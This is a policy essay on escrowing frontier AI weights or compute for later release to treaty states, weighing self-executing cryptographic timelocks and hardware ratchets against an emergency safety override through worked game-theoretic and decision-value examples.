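# Irrevocable release of escrowed AI capabilities and the emergency safety override

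## What AI escrow is, and why an override is a problem

An AI escrow is an arrangement in which a company or state places a powerful AI model, or the computing power to run one, with a third party or behind a cryptographic lock, so that other states or organisations receive it once agreed conditions are met. The idea is part of a wider debate about how countries without leading AI developers might share in the technology. Nobody appears to have built such an escrow. The hardest design problem is whether anyone should be able to stop the release if people learn after the deposit that the model is dangerous. Without such an override, the dangerous model would be released anyway. But an override would make the recipients depend on the goodwill of whoever controls it, and they wanted an escrow to escape that kind of dependence.

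### Weights, compute and escrow

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that hold what the model learned in training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on when developers should publish weights, describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. Anyone who has a copy can run the model and alter it. Producing the file is enormously expensive, but copying it is cheap. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) points out that a thief could in some cases use the full model at a tiny fraction of what the training cost.

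Compute means the chips and computing capacity that developers use to train or run AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, projected that if trends held, training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) could by 2030 need five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants supply, and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. Very few states could pay for that. A state with a copy of the weights avoids most of the expense, which is why the US telecommunications agency (NTIA) worried in *Geopolitical Considerations* that freely available weights would let rival countries sidestep American chip controls. The state would still need chips to run the model, so an escrow might hold weights, compute or both.

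In a house sale, the buyer pays a deposit to an escrow agent whom both sides trust, and the agent passes it to the seller when the sale completes. In an AI escrow, the depositor is the company or state that gives the asset to the agent, and the recipient is the state or organisation to which it is promised. The release condition is the date, event or finding that triggers the asset's release to the recipient.

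Very little has been written directly about AI escrow. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) covers escrow in about a page, as one of its "speculative mechanisms", and the escrowed asset is a bond that the United States would forfeit for breaking a promise, not a capability that others would receive. Writers on AI treaties have concentrated on the restrictions and said little about how they end, a gap that *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) aims to fill. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) warns that current development may exclude billions of people from the benefits of AI, and finds no systematic mechanism for preventing this. Much of the evidence on escrow and overrides therefore has to come from treaties, trade, finance and blockchains, where similar promises have a longer history.

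### Why a signature might not be enough

Under most proposals for an international AI regime, states would give something up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have states halt dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed safely. Belfield would let only states with certified oversight of frontier AI import advanced chips, and relies on access to those chips to persuade states to join. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists a similar inducement among leading AI states' motives for sharing benefits, since they can make access conditional on common rules.

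A promise of later release would fit such a bargain well. States would hold back now in return for a frontier model in a few years. But the incumbent (a party that already has the capability and gains if others receive it late) needs the recipients' cooperation at the start. By the delivery date it has already had years of that cooperation, so it has less reason to deliver. Its main remaining reason is the damage to its reputation if it defaults. Finke thinks reputation would be the main thing holding great powers to an AI agreement unless they could halt one another's development by technical means.

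The worry became concrete in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Three days later the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers kept a preview version of Mythos while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. A set of American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, after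 the government gave approval on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced worldwide access to Fable 5 from the following day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had meanwhile asked a second company, OpenAI, to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

Other governments noticed, and leaders at that month's G7 summit discussed a scheme for sharing frontier models with "trusted partners". The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said the technology's potential should be available to all countries (The National, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026). The EU's most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, then went to Washington, where his first request was guaranteed access to American chips and models. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill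 Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that he returned without even an informal assurance.

Reiners thinks Europeans overreacted. He argues that the shutdown was a hasty response to a reported jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), made with the only legal tool available, and that a government trying to coerce its allies has less self-destructive ways to do it. He may well be right about the motive, but a state deciding whether to give up its own AI programme cannot rely on a favourable reading of another government's motives, and Reiners too wants the US government to guarantee access. The episode did not involve an escrow, and nobody had promised the users anything permanent, but it shows why a government might ask for an escrow.

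### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, a laboratory deposits the weights of a frontier model on 1 January 2027. The members of a treaty, who have agreed to limit their own AI development, are to receive the weights 1,096 days later, on 1 January 2030. A panel of 15 key holders oversees the deposit. Each has one share of a secret key, or one signature that counts towards a decision. The threshold is the number of key holders who must act together for a decision to take effect.

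Here the laboratory is the depositor and the treaty members are the recipients. The laboratory and its home government are incumbents, since each month of delay prolongs their lead. The release is self-executing if the weights go out on the release date without anyone having to make a further decision. Timelock encryption, which aims to produce a message that people can open only after a chosen date, is one possible tool for this. An override is any power to prevent, delay or undo the release on safety grounds. It may be a hold, which delays release for a limited time, or a veto, which blocks release for as long as its holder wishes.

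The example makes the large assumption that the weights stay secret for the full three years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cautions that security good enough to keep weights from the most capable states could take many years to develop. A theft in 2028 would in effect release the weights early to a recipient nobody chose.

### Irrevocable promises and irreversible releases

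Discussions of escrow easily run together two properties that come apart in practice. A promise is irrevocable if nobody can cancel it before it is carried out. A release is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects afterwards. In the example, irrevocability concerns what anyone can do up to 1 January 2030, and irreversibility what anyone can do from that day on. An escrow can have either property without the other:

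| | Recipients get copies of the weights | Recipients get hosted access or a licence to use chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody can cancel the promise** | The weights go out on 1 January 2030 whatever anyone has learned, and nobody can recall them | Access begins on 1 January 2030 whatever anyone has learned, but somebody can end it later |
| **Somebody can cancel the promise** | The panel can stop the release until the last day of 2029 and can do nothing afterwards | Somebody can refuse access before the date and withdraw it after |

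With hosted access, the model stays on the supplier's machines and the recipient sends it requests over a network. Users of Fable 5 had hosted access, which is why they could lose the model in an evening and get it back within three weeks. It also let Anthropic repair the weakness by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in question more than 99% of the time. If treaty members had held the weights on their own computers, Anthropic could only have offered them the classifier and hoped they installed it, and no one could have watched for misuse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats confining the weights to a few secured sites as a promising way to monitor all use of a model, and possibly the only one, but this stops working once copies spread.

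However, hosted access is only partly reversible. A recipient who used a hosted model to find flaws in a power grid's software would still have the list of flaws after the supplier cut the connection. Hosting is also a problem for recipients, because a guarantee that access will begin on 1 January 2030 secures only one day of use if the host can end access at will on 2 January.

The dangerous combination is in the top-left cell of the table, where the promise is irrevocable and the release is irreversible. Recipients also have the most reason to want this combination, because once they hold the weights they need nothing from anyone except chips and electricity.

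### The dilemma in its strict form

An escrow with an override might keep the lock shut if a valid stop order arrives before the release date. An order is valid if enough key holders signed it in time with the right keys. The lock can check this, but not whether the model is dangerous. Any group of key holders that can block a dangerous model can therefore block a safe one with the same signatures, and removing their power to block safe models would also remove their power to block dangerous ones.

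The order of June 2026 worked in this way, but through a company's legal department rather than a lock. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, set out three rival explanations for it: the jailbreak, Anthropic's sharing of a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission, and a running quarrel over the limits that Anthropic had tried to put on the Pentagon's use of its models. The jailbreak is a safety reason and the quarrel plainly is not, but the models would have gone offline on the same evening under any of the three. Anthropic disputed the grounds but complied. It nevertheless said in its statement that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

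The treaty could require the panel to publish its reasons, let a court review them and fine anyone who acts in bad faith. Such rules may matter a great deal. They could make key holders less willing to stop a safe release, but the key holders would still be able to stop it. Making release depend on a safety test would move that power to the tester, because somebody must run the test and sign the result, and the lock checks the signature rather than the danger itself.

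Since no rule removes the power, a lot depends on how its holders would use it. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 escrows like the one in the example, suppose 50 hold a model that turns out to be dangerous. With no override, all 50 would be released. Suppose instead that panels stop nine in ten of the dangerous releases and, through error or self-interest, one in five of the safe ones. Only 5 dangerous models would then be released, but the panels would also stop 190 safe ones, so 45 of their 235 stops would be warranted.

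Whether that is a good trade depends partly on how much harm one dangerous release does and whether the two rates are accurate. If the harm is catastrophic, 190 broken promises may be justified, although states that foresee such odds may never sign the treaty. The nine-in-ten rate holds only if people usually discover the danger before the release date and stopping the release still helps. The one-in-five rate is a guess about how often override holders use the override to delay.

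There are four main answers to the dilemma. The first is to have no override, so that the treaty members receive the weights on 1 January 2030 even if someone finds a grave danger in December. The second is to keep the override and accept that the recipients must trust whoever holds it. The third is a limited override, which is meant to keep most of the protection while requiring less trust, either by writing a safety test into the release condition or by giving the panel a strictly bounded veto. The fourth is to release only what somebody can take back, such as hosted access or licensed chips, and never give the recipients the weights.

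## The case for a release that nobody can stop

The case against an override starts from the fact that the recipients cooperate for years before the incumbent has to deliver. If anyone can suspend the handover, the recipients must guess what that party will want in three years, so the promise is worth less to them now.

### A promise that gets harder to keep

Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which arises when the best plan to announce today is not the plan its maker will want to carry out later. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the standard account in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using patents as one example. A government that wants inventions promises inventors a temporary monopoly. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if anybody could make it, so a government that chose the best policy afresh each year would cancel the patent. Inventors would expect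 this and invest less. Kydland and Prescott concluded that such a government can do worse than one that follows a fixed rule, even if it is competent and wants only the public good.

The invented treaty has the same structure. Suppose the incumbent government values three years of restraint by the other members at 10, in arbitrary units, and expects to lose 6 when they receive the weights. In January 2027 the bargain is worth 4 to it. By December 2029 it has already received the benefit worth 10, and it would still lose 6 by delivering the weights. If it would lose only 3 by breaking its promise, it will default. The other members can work this out in 2027, so they refuse to sign, and the incumbent gets nothing instead of the 4 it would have gained if it had been unable to default.

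If the incumbent had stood to lose only 2 by delivering, concern for its reputation would have been enough to make it deliver. An override weakens even that incentive, because it lets a government keep the weights without openly breaking the treaty. The government can cite the treaty's safety clause, and outsiders may never learn whether the danger was real. If, with that excuse, the incumbent would lose only 1 by defaulting instead of 3, it will default even when it would lose only 2 by delivering.

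### Why a stronger incumbent is harder to bind

Patell and Guest examine a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten another state's survival. They find two reasons why rivals would struggle to believe it. One is the power-shift problem. The promise has to hold after AI has made the promising state much stronger, when penalties that once looked heavy may look trivial. In their model, a state gains V by breaking its word and incurs a penalty m, so an aggressive state keeps its word only if m is at least as large as V. AI could raise V and shrink m within the same few years. Spending money up front to show good faith does not help, because an aggressive state would willingly spend as much to keep its rivals from acting until it was ready.

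The other reason is the type-shift problem, which is that a state's aims can change along with the people who run it. If the laboratory in the example is American, a promise from January 2027 falls due under a president who did not make it.

Patell and Guest contrast costly signals of this kind with foreclosure guarantees, which make the forbidden act extremely difficult or impossible. Rivals who were confident in such a guarantee would not need to predict American motives. Patell and Guest discuss guarantees against military domination, but a release that nobody can stop would be a foreclosure guarantee against withholding. It would work regardless of the values of V and m or who was president.

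They see three difficulties with their own escrow, which would hold a bond that the United States could forfeit. The United States could wait until it had its bond back and then attack. Nobody knows how large a bond would deter a country that AI had made vastly richer. And a country able to dominate its rivals might seize the bond. To address the first difficulty, they suggest leaving American chips in a foreign jurisdiction indefinitely while the United States uses them remotely.

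An escrow of promised weights avoids this timing problem because the asset never goes back to the incumbent, and it does not need a penalty large enough to deter anyone. But a model from 2027 may be worth little by 2030 if the incumbent has kept training better ones, and locking the old weights cannot prevent that. An incumbent that could not cancel the release might also still attack the machines that carry it out.

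Patell and Guest also address the override problem. They consider punishments that would take effect automatically after an American first strike, and compare them with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Under that deal, a complaint of serious non-compliance would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. They leave open whether an automatic punishment should have a similar off-switch, which might let a dominant state escape the punishment but could also keep a false alarm from becoming a disaster.

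### Locks that open after enough computation

A self-executing release needs a lock that opens without anyone's consent. Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler (2023), in *tlock*, built one that relies on a network of key holders. The time-lock puzzle, which the cryptographers Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed in 1996, needs no key holders. It hides a message behind a calculation that should take a known number of years and that nobody can speed up by adding computers.

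To make a puzzle, the creator picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product, n. Nobody else can feasibly work out p and q from n. The solver starts with 2, squares it, divides by n and keeps the remainder, then does the same to the remainder, for t squarings in all. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers finish no faster than one. The final result is the remainder when 2 to the power 2<sup>t</sup> is divided by n. The creator, who knows p and q, can get the same result much faster by first replacing the exponent 2<sup>t</sup> with its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

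A small example shows the shortcut. With p = 11 and q = 23, n is 253, and ten squarings give 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and finally 71. The creator instead divides 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, by 10 × 22 = 220, which leaves a remainder of 144. Raising 2 to the power 144 and dividing by 253 also leaves 71. The shortcut saves almost no work here, but in a puzzle of trillions of squarings it reduces the creator's work to a few thousand multiplications. The creator then combines the message with the final number and publishes the result, according to Rivest's slides for MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Anyone who reaches the final number can recover the message. In an escrow, the message would be the key to the weights.

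A puzzle has no operators, so there is nobody to bribe, sue or order to stop. Anyone who stole p and q could open it at once, but the depositor could destroy both numbers after making the puzzle. The main weakness is that the release date is hard to set reliably. In 1999 Rivest made a puzzle called LCS35 to seal a time capsule at MIT, and he intended it to last 35 years. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved it about 15 years early. This took roughly 80 trillion squarings and three and a half years of computing. According to Gailly and colleagues, Fabrot used a single core of a modern processor, and a separate effort on specialised hardware needed only two months.

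These figures imply about 720,000 squarings a second for Fabrot's processor and 15 million for the specialised hardware, a ratio of 21. If the depositor in the example sets a puzzle to last 1,096 days on Fabrot's processor, the specialised hardware would open it in 52 days. If the depositor instead sets it to last 1,096 days on the specialised hardware, a recipient with Fabrot's processor would need 63 years. A puzzle therefore sets no common release date, because whoever has the best hardware gets the model first, whether or not they signed the treaty. Rivest has since issued a replacement puzzle, which is expected to last at least 15 years, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*.

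### Locks that open when a network signs the date

The tlock system keeps better time because it follows a clock. It uses the League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that each run one or more servers, known as nodes. Using software called drand, the nodes jointly publish a fresh random number every few seconds for purposes such as blockchains and gambling systems. Gailly and colleagues realised that these numbers could also serve as keys. Leaving out a step that guards against tampering, the system works as follows:

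1. The nodes jointly create a secret number, s. Each node ends up with one share of it, and the whole of s never sits on any machine. They publish a matching public key, P = sG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which nobody can feasibly work back from sG to s.
2. The network divides time into numbered rounds. With rounds of three seconds, midnight on 1 January 2030 falls about 31.6 million rounds after the deposit, and anyone can work out its round number, R, in advance.
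3. The depositor encrypts the weights under an ordinary key and time-locks only that key, which is tiny. To do this it picks a random number r, publishes U = rG, and hides the key behind a mask, e(P, H(R))<sup>r</sup>. Here H turns the round number into a point on a related curve, and e is a pairing, an operation in which multipliers come out as exponents: e(aX, bY) = e(X, Y)<sup>ab</sup>.
4. When round R arrives, each node signs the round number with its share of the secret. Once a threshold of nodes has signed, their partial signatures combine into one full signature, sH(R), which the network publishes as it does in every round.
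5. Anyone who has the locked file computes e(U, sH(R)). This equals e(G, H(R))<sup>rs</sup>, and so does the depositor's mask. The recipient removes the mask, recovers the ordinary key and opens the weights.

The network's signature on a date is thus the decryption key for everything that anyone has locked to that date. The operators do no extra work and need not know that the weights exist. In tlock they can block the weights only by withholding the signature for the whole round, which also keeps every other item due in that round locked. In a timelock service that Michael Rabin and Christopher Thorpe proposed in 2006, the agents would have had to act on each encrypted item separately, so they could have refused one and served the rest.

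How much protection this gives depends on how many other people have locked important data to the same round. The newer drand networks sign each round number independently of the last, so operators could in principle skip one three-second round and continue with the next. A depositor who wanted to make blocking more disruptive would choose a round that many others were relying on.

### What the network's operators could still do

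This design has no stop control, but the operators keep a good deal of power. In the network that Gailly and colleagues described in 2023, 13 of the 23 nodes had to sign. Any 13 could therefore sign a future round number early and open everything locked to it. Any 11 could block a release by refusing to sign, because only 12 would remain. Raising the threshold makes early opening harder but blocking easier. In a talk the same year, Gailly and colleagues described a network of 21 nodes in 18 organisations, and the League now has 15 organisations, according to drand's website. If each of the 15 ran one node and the threshold was a bare majority, any 8 could open a release early or block it.

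These operators are subject to national laws. In 2023 the network had nodes in the United States, South America, Europe and Asia, and kept no more than 30% of them with any one cloud provider. That spread helps, but a government with legal authority over 11 of the 23 could have ordered them to stop signing. drand's *Security Model* also explains that an attacker who runs one node and takes about half the others offline can make its own signature the last one needed, and then decide when the full signature appears.

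The group of operators can also change through resharing, in which the current nodes create new shares for a new set of nodes while the public key stays the same. The people who can open or block the escrow in 2030 may therefore be people no treaty member had heard of in 2027. drand recommends frequent resharing, because a share stolen before the change can't be combined with shares created after it. But resharing doesn't change the secret, so 13 former operators who had kept their old shares could still rebuild it.

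The League has already voted to shut down a timelock network, fastnet, which it launched in March 2023. Within months, developers discovered that fastnet's signatures did not comply with a technical standard. Romailler (2023) explained in *fastnet is being sunset, long live quicknet* that the fault was not a security problem, but the members still decided to replace the network, cut it from 21 nodes to 14 in the meantime and close it that December. They would then delete their shares, so anything locked to a later date would stay locked for good. The members could not contact the affected users because they did not know who those users were. drand later gave users until 31 October 2024 to move.

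Romailler advised users to lock their material again on the new network. This advice is a serious problem for an escrow because it relies on the depositor still wanting to deliver. An incumbent that regretted its promise could do nothing, and the lock would never open. A three-year lock on a network that may close sooner is therefore revocable in practice, even though nobody designed it to be.

Early opening has also been possible. From June 2024 to February 2025, a flaw in the drand software would have let a single rogue operator take over the network. McClurg (2025) explains in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* that the operator could have sent commands on behalf of the other nodes, expelled them one by one and lowered the threshold until its own nodes could recover the entire secret. Reviewers had read every line of the new code and auditors had checked the changes to the cryptography,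 yet the flaw remained until another operator reported it. The developers issued a fix the next day. McClurg is confident that nobody exploited the flaw on any major network, because the attack would have been obvious. If the network had been protecting escrowed weights, however, noticing the attack would not have reversed their release.

### What the recipients need from the first day

Recipients cannot use a signature on the date unless they have the encrypted weights. If the weights are stored only on the depositor's servers, the depositor can stop the release by deleting them. Recipients therefore need their own copies from the start, preferably in several countries.

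Copies can leak, however, and tlock lets anyone with a copy open it once the signature appears. To restrict this, Gailly and colleagues describe encrypting the material to the recipient's own public key before time-locking it. An outsider who opened the time lock would then still need the recipient's private key. Treaty members would have to guard their private keys for three years, and one careless or disloyal member could still give outsiders access.

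The recipients also need to know what the file contains. Encrypted weights look the same as encrypted random numbers, so a depositor could lock up a weaker model, a sabotaged one or no model at all. The recipients would find out in 2030, after they had kept their side of the bargain. They cannot decrypt a copy to check, because that would give them the model before the release date.

An inspector whom both sides trust could test the model, watch the depositor encrypt it and certify the result. This would again require a trusted party, but only on the day of the deposit, when the incumbent still wants the recipients' cooperation. The cryptographic alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It would have to show that the time-locked part contains the right key and that this key decrypts the large file into the promised weights.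 Gailly and colleagues listed proofs about time-locked material as future work in their 2023 talk. Producing such a proof for a frontier model's weights would probably take a huge amount of computation.

### A lock that nobody can strengthen

Handing out the file on the first day also means that the encryption on those copies can't be strengthened later. If mathematicians find a weakness in 2028, the depositor can encrypt its own copy again, but the recipients' copies will keep the old encryption. Quantum computers, which would use quantum physics to solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers, pose the same problem. Gailly and colleagues acknowledge that such a machine would break both the signatures and the encryption in tlock and expose everything encrypted with it. A large quantum computer could also break Rivest's type of puzzle by finding p and q from n. In documentation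 dated April 2026, Cloudflare, an internet company that helped set up the drand network, still listed protection against quantum computers as something to investigate.

Ordinary encryption of the weights would probably be much harder to break than the time lock on the small key, so that key is the weak point. The depositor could give the recipients the large file and leave the locked key with custodians until 2030. But the custodians could then refuse to hand over the key.

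Adding a second network can protect against early opening or against a blocked release, but not both. If the depositor splits the key between two independent networks, recipients need both signatures. The weights then open early only if both networks fail, but either network can block the release. If the depositor instead locks a complete copy of the key to each network, blocking the release requires both to fail, but a breach of either opens the weights early. An incumbent worried about early opening will want the split key, while recipients worried about delay will want the two copies. A third network eases this conflict, because the depositor can split the key so that any two of the three signatures recover it. The weights then stay locked if one network leaks its signature early, and still come out on time if one fails to sign. Two leaks would still open the weights early, and two missing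 signatures would block the release. If all three networks relied on the same mathematics, a single advance could also break all of them at once. The treaty has to settle the design before the deposit, because nobody can change it afterwards.

### Chips with rules that can only loosen

An irrevocable release of compute needs a different mechanism, because the asset is a working machine, not a file. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers a proposed device that would sit next to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure and block any computation that broke an agreed set of rules. A group of approvers, probably major states, would sign updates to the rules. In the basic design, each update expires after a period such as three months, which forces chip owners to accept new rules and gives the approvers power over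 the owners.

Aarne and Petrie also describe a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive. The simplest way to build one is to remove the forced updates. Owners then install an update only if it allows them something new, and nobody can make them accept one that takes a permission away. Aarne and Petrie imagine that, after a serious AI incident, states might ban all large computations on the new chips and then add permanent exceptions for particular types of work as they learned which were safe.

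A ratchet protects permissions that the approvers have already granted but does not oblige them to grant the next one, so on its own it would not deliver anything on 1 January 2030. The treaty could add what *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls a binding commitment, a rule that a chip's owner accepts voluntarily, cannot remove for a set period, and can prove to others is in force. The recipients might keep the chips on their own territory, under a commitment not to use them to train frontier models until the release date. If the chips needed no further update, the commitment would then lapse without anyone's approval.

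The drawback is much the same as with weights. Aarne and Petrie point out that under a ratchet nobody can force owners to repair a security flaw in the original software, or add a new kind of enforcement later. Better algorithms may also bring dangerous work below the size limit, where the chips allow it without an exception. An approved type of work would remain approved even if it turned out to be dangerous. Aarne and Petrie also propose a narrower permanent right, a "bill of rights" under which small computations would always be allowed whatever the approvers did. They expect this to be very hard to build into early versions. None of this is ready to use, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the underlying technology could take several years to develop.

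### Why an incumbent might sign

An obvious objection is that no incumbent would agree to any of this. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would today give up its sovereignty in the ways their speculative mechanisms require, and they are not sure it should. An incumbent that promised to release a frontier model, whatever anyone learned in the meantime, would be making a similar concession.

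The reply based on time inconsistency is that the incumbent benefits from binding itself. In the example, it gains 4 if it cannot break its promise and nothing otherwise. But this depends on the recipients having something worth 10 to offer. If the incumbent expects to stay ahead whatever they do, or can hold them back in other ways, such as export controls, their restraint is worth little to it and it has no reason to sign.

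Aarne and Petrie offer a rough way to test whether a leading state would join an AI treaty. They set the value of cooperating at 1. The value of racing is the value of winning multiplied by the chance of winning and the chance of avoiding catastrophe. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, as in their sample figures, a state should cooperate when its chance of winning is below 74%. They argue that even a leader with an 80% chance might join on plausible assumptions. With the sample figures, that leader would not join, because racing is worth 1.08 (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8). If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, racing is worth only 0.96 and the leader should join.

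That leaves a margin of 0.04, and the model does not yet include an escrow. If handing over the weights lowers the leader's payoff by more than 0.04, it will stay out unless the other states make up the difference with concessions, as Aarne and Petrie suggest they could. The model also treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe that destroys both sides, and Aarne and Petrie accept that a more realistic assumption could make racing more attractive. An irrevocable escrow therefore looks acceptable to a leader that fears an AI race or is unsure of winning it, but hard to sell to one that expects to race safely and win.

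The incumbent can also adjust what it deposits. A laboratory that knows it can never stop the release has a strong reason to test the model thoroughly beforehand and to choose one it would be willing to see in other hands even in bad circumstances. That makes the escrow safer and the incumbent more willing to sign, but the recipients may get a weaker model or have to wait longer for it. They may even prefer a better model whose release somebody can stop.

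## The case for keeping an emergency override

During the three-year escrow, people will learn a good deal about the model. The laboratory will go on using its own copy, researchers will study similar models, and criminals may find uses for those models that nobody tested for. If nobody can stop the release, none of this knowledge can affect it, and the treaty members lose the main safety benefit of waiting.

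### What it is worth to be able to wait

Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s while studying wilderness preservation. A valley flooded by a dam can't be restored, but developers who leave it alone this year can still dam it next year. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) argued that if people may later learn how much the wilderness is worth, a planner should count the chance to use that knowledge as an extra benefit of preserving it. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The OECD defines this benefit, called quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only if the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible and more information is expected. Even a planner who isn't cautious and cares only about the average outcome should count it.

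An escrow of weights seems to meet all these conditions, because handing the weights to several states would be about as hard to reverse as publishing them openly, which Khawam (2026) discusses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the benefit can be. Suppose that releasing a safe model is worth 10, releasing a dangerous one does harm of 200, and the chance of danger is 4%. Releasing today is then worth 1.6 on average (0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 200). Suppose also that waiting a year reduces the value of releasing a safe model from 10 to 9. A planner who expects to learn nothing in that year values a later release at 0.64 and so releases now. A planner who expects to find out for certain whether the model is dangerous would release it only if it was safe, which is worth 8.64 on average (0.96 × 9). Learning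 therefore adds 8 to the value of waiting, but only if somebody can act on the answer.

The result is firmest for all-or-nothing choices, such as handing over a file of weights. For choices of degree, such as how many chips to license, it depends on further conditions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

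*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. It distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by doing, which means learning about a technology by using more of it. An escrow allows both, because the laboratory can run its own copy while the recipients wait. Waiting also gives people time to reduce the danger, so a model that was unsafe to release in December might be safe by June.

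Their main result concerns time inconsistency. In their model, a regulator oversees an AI firm that gains more from the technology than society does, or suffers less of the harm. The regulator's best protection against the worst case is a cap on how fast the firm can expand the technology, which the regulator adjusts as information arrives. Among policies that protect society equally well, this is the only one the regulator would still want to carry out later. So a rule that responds to new information can be credible without being irrevocable. But the model assumes a regulator that wants what is good for society, and an incumbent that profits from delay has a different aim. The result therefore supports an override only if someone other than the incumbent holds it.

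Waiting is also less useful if other people are not waiting. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model delays only those who cannot get something similar elsewhere. In Commey's illustrative figures, a sophisticated adversary such as a hostile state agency finds a substitute after 1.05 years on average, and ordinary defenders after 1.43 years. After a one-year hold, the adversary has a 61% chance of having a substitute, and the defenders have a 50% chance. Commey does not conclude that release is better, since release would also equip many opportunists who had no other source, and nobody could recall the copies.

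A hold does more good if defenders use the time to prepare. If selected defenders get the model early and need six months on average to put protections in place, then on Commey's assumptions they have a 64% chance of finishing within a one-year hold and before the adversary finds a substitute.

### Dangers that nobody listed

Economists who study contracts doubt that a treaty could replace an override by listing, in 2027, every finding that would stop the release. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Oliver Hart (2017) observes that real contracts are ambiguous and omit important things because the parties cannot foresee every event. In 1983 he and Sanford Grossman realised that a critical question is then who has the right to decide about whatever the contract omits. They called this the residual control right.

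The drafters of the hypothetical treaty might list dangers such as help with biological weapons and attacks on power grids, but they could not list one that researchers first describe in 2029, or one that arises only because another technology has changed in the meantime. If the release is irrevocable, the recipients get the weights even when such a danger has emerged.

Irrevocable release leaves little room for renegotiation, which is how parties to an ordinary contract deal with a surprise. Suppose that in December 2029 the laboratory, its government and every recipient agreed that the model was too dangerous to release. With a timelock, they could stop the release only by destroying every copy of the locked file, or the recipients' private keys if the design used them, and they would have to hope that no thief had a copy that could still be opened.

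An override that required every recipient's consent could stop the release of a dangerous model. The incumbent could not use it to delay a safe release, since the recipients would refuse. But a single reckless recipient could also withhold consent, and the dangerous model would then go out to all of them.

### How much misuse is too much?

An override that fewer people can invoke would stop more dangerous releases, but they could also misuse it. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much misuse would cancel out the protection. It uses six quantities:

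- p is the chance that the model is dangerous.
- B = 10 is the benefit of releasing a safe model.
- H = 200 is the harm from releasing a dangerous one.
- d = 80% is the share of dangerous models that the override holder's safety test catches.
- f = 10% is the share of safe models that the test wrongly flags.
- a is the chance that the holder blocks the release whatever the test shows, for reasons of its own.

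Without an override, the escrow is worth (1 − p)B − pH on average. With one, it is worth (1 − a)[(1 − p)(1 − f)B − p(1 − d)H]. The first term in the square brackets is the benefit from safe models that pass the test, and the second is the harm from dangerous models that pass it. A blocked release counts as zero.

| Chance of danger (p) | Value with no override | Value with an override that nobody misuses | Override is better if the chance of misuse (a) is |
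|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.95 | 8.76 | never low enough |
| 1% | 7.90 | 8.51 | below about 7% |
| 2% | 5.80 | 8.02 | below about 28% |
| 5% | −0.50 | 6.55 | anything at all |

At p = 1%, the test prevents an average of 1.6 in harm, but its false alarms offset 0.99 of that. This leaves the override an advantage of only 0.61, which a little misuse would eliminate. When p is below about 0.6%, the false alarms outweigh the harm prevented, so even an honest holder does more harm than good. At 5%, automatic release is worse than no release, so even a holder who blocked everything would improve on it.

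The answer therefore depends heavily on how dangerous people think the model is. Two governments that both expect the override holder to misuse it in one case out of five should disagree about the override if one puts the danger at 1% and the other at 2%. The answer also depends on the size of the harm, H. If H were 20,000 instead of 200, automatic release would be worse than no release once the danger exceeded 0.05%.

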